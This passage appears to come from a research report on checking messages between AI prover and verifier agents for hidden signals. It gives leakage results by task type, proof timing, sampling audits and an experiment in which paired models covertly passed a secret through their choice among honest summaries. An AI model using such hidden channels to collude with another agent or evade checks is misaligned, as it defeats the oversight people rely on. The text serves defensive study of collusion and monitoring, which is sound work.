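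Results for individual kinds of task were less reassuring. The table covers five of the six kinds that Tailor tested with open-weight models.

| Kind of task | Decoder advantage | Tasks completed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 0.024 | 92.0% |
| Group decisions | 0.036 | 98.2% |
| Tool use | 0.131 | 60.1% |
| Planning | 0.345 | 67.0% |
| Negotiation | 0.345 | 84.2% |

If a hidden value had four equally likely settings, an advantage of 0.345 would mean guessing it correctly about 60% of the time instead of 25%. Tailor attributes the weak results for planning and tool use to the larger number of acceptable actions in those tasks. This fits planning well, but tool use stands out more for its low success rate than for its leakage. Tailor describes the checks as fully enforced in the strict tests but does not say the same of these runs, so looser enforcement may explain part of the difference.

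In a further test, an attacker searched for ways to encode a hidden value while keeping the messages useful. The best decoder advantage was 0.05, but the worst-case leakage estimate was 2.585 bits, or log₂6, the most that a free choice among six messages can carry. A decoder that received 2.585 bits about six equally likely values would have had an advantage of 0.83. The leakage estimate may therefore reflect how much the messages could carry rather than how much the decoder recovered.

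The attacker chose from a fixed set of transformations, such as permuting values. Tailor did not test whether a prover and verifier trained together under a shared reward would develop a code, which is the most important test for collusion. The decoders could also have missed a code that a trained partner would read.

Full proofs are slow, with a median of 27.53 seconds per turn, so a ten-turn conversation would take more than four and a half minutes. When the system proved only every sixth turn, the other turns took a median of 0.327 milliseconds, and the average fell to about 4.6 seconds per turn. The format checks still ran on every turn, but without a proof they relied partly on the sender's claims.

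For private systems, Tailor suggests that outsiders audit a random sample of accepted messages. A sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of catching at least one violation if 10% of messages broke the rules, but only an 18% chance if 1% did. Such audits work better for long transfers than for verdict codes.

### When several answers are acceptable

Language models can already use a choice among honest messages to pass on a secret. In an experiment in *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren et al., 2026), the sender had to choose one of four faithful summaries of the same public report. Pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol models learned to communicate a secret with four possible values this way, and the receiver named it correctly 95% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

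In another version, the sender wrote its own summaries and the receiver correctly identified the secret 98.8% of the time. When Dineen and colleagues replaced every summary with one standard reply, accuracy fell to 27.5%. This mainly confirms that the receiver had been reading the secret from the summaries. Replacing them lost no useful information, because the public report was the same every time.

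A prover's messages have to change from case to case. If a case has several acceptable messages, the prover can signal through its choice among them unless a rule picks one. For the earlier review with five sentences that each prove it is positive, the rule could require the prover to show the first. This would remove the choice only if someone other than the prover and verifier decides which sentences count as proof.
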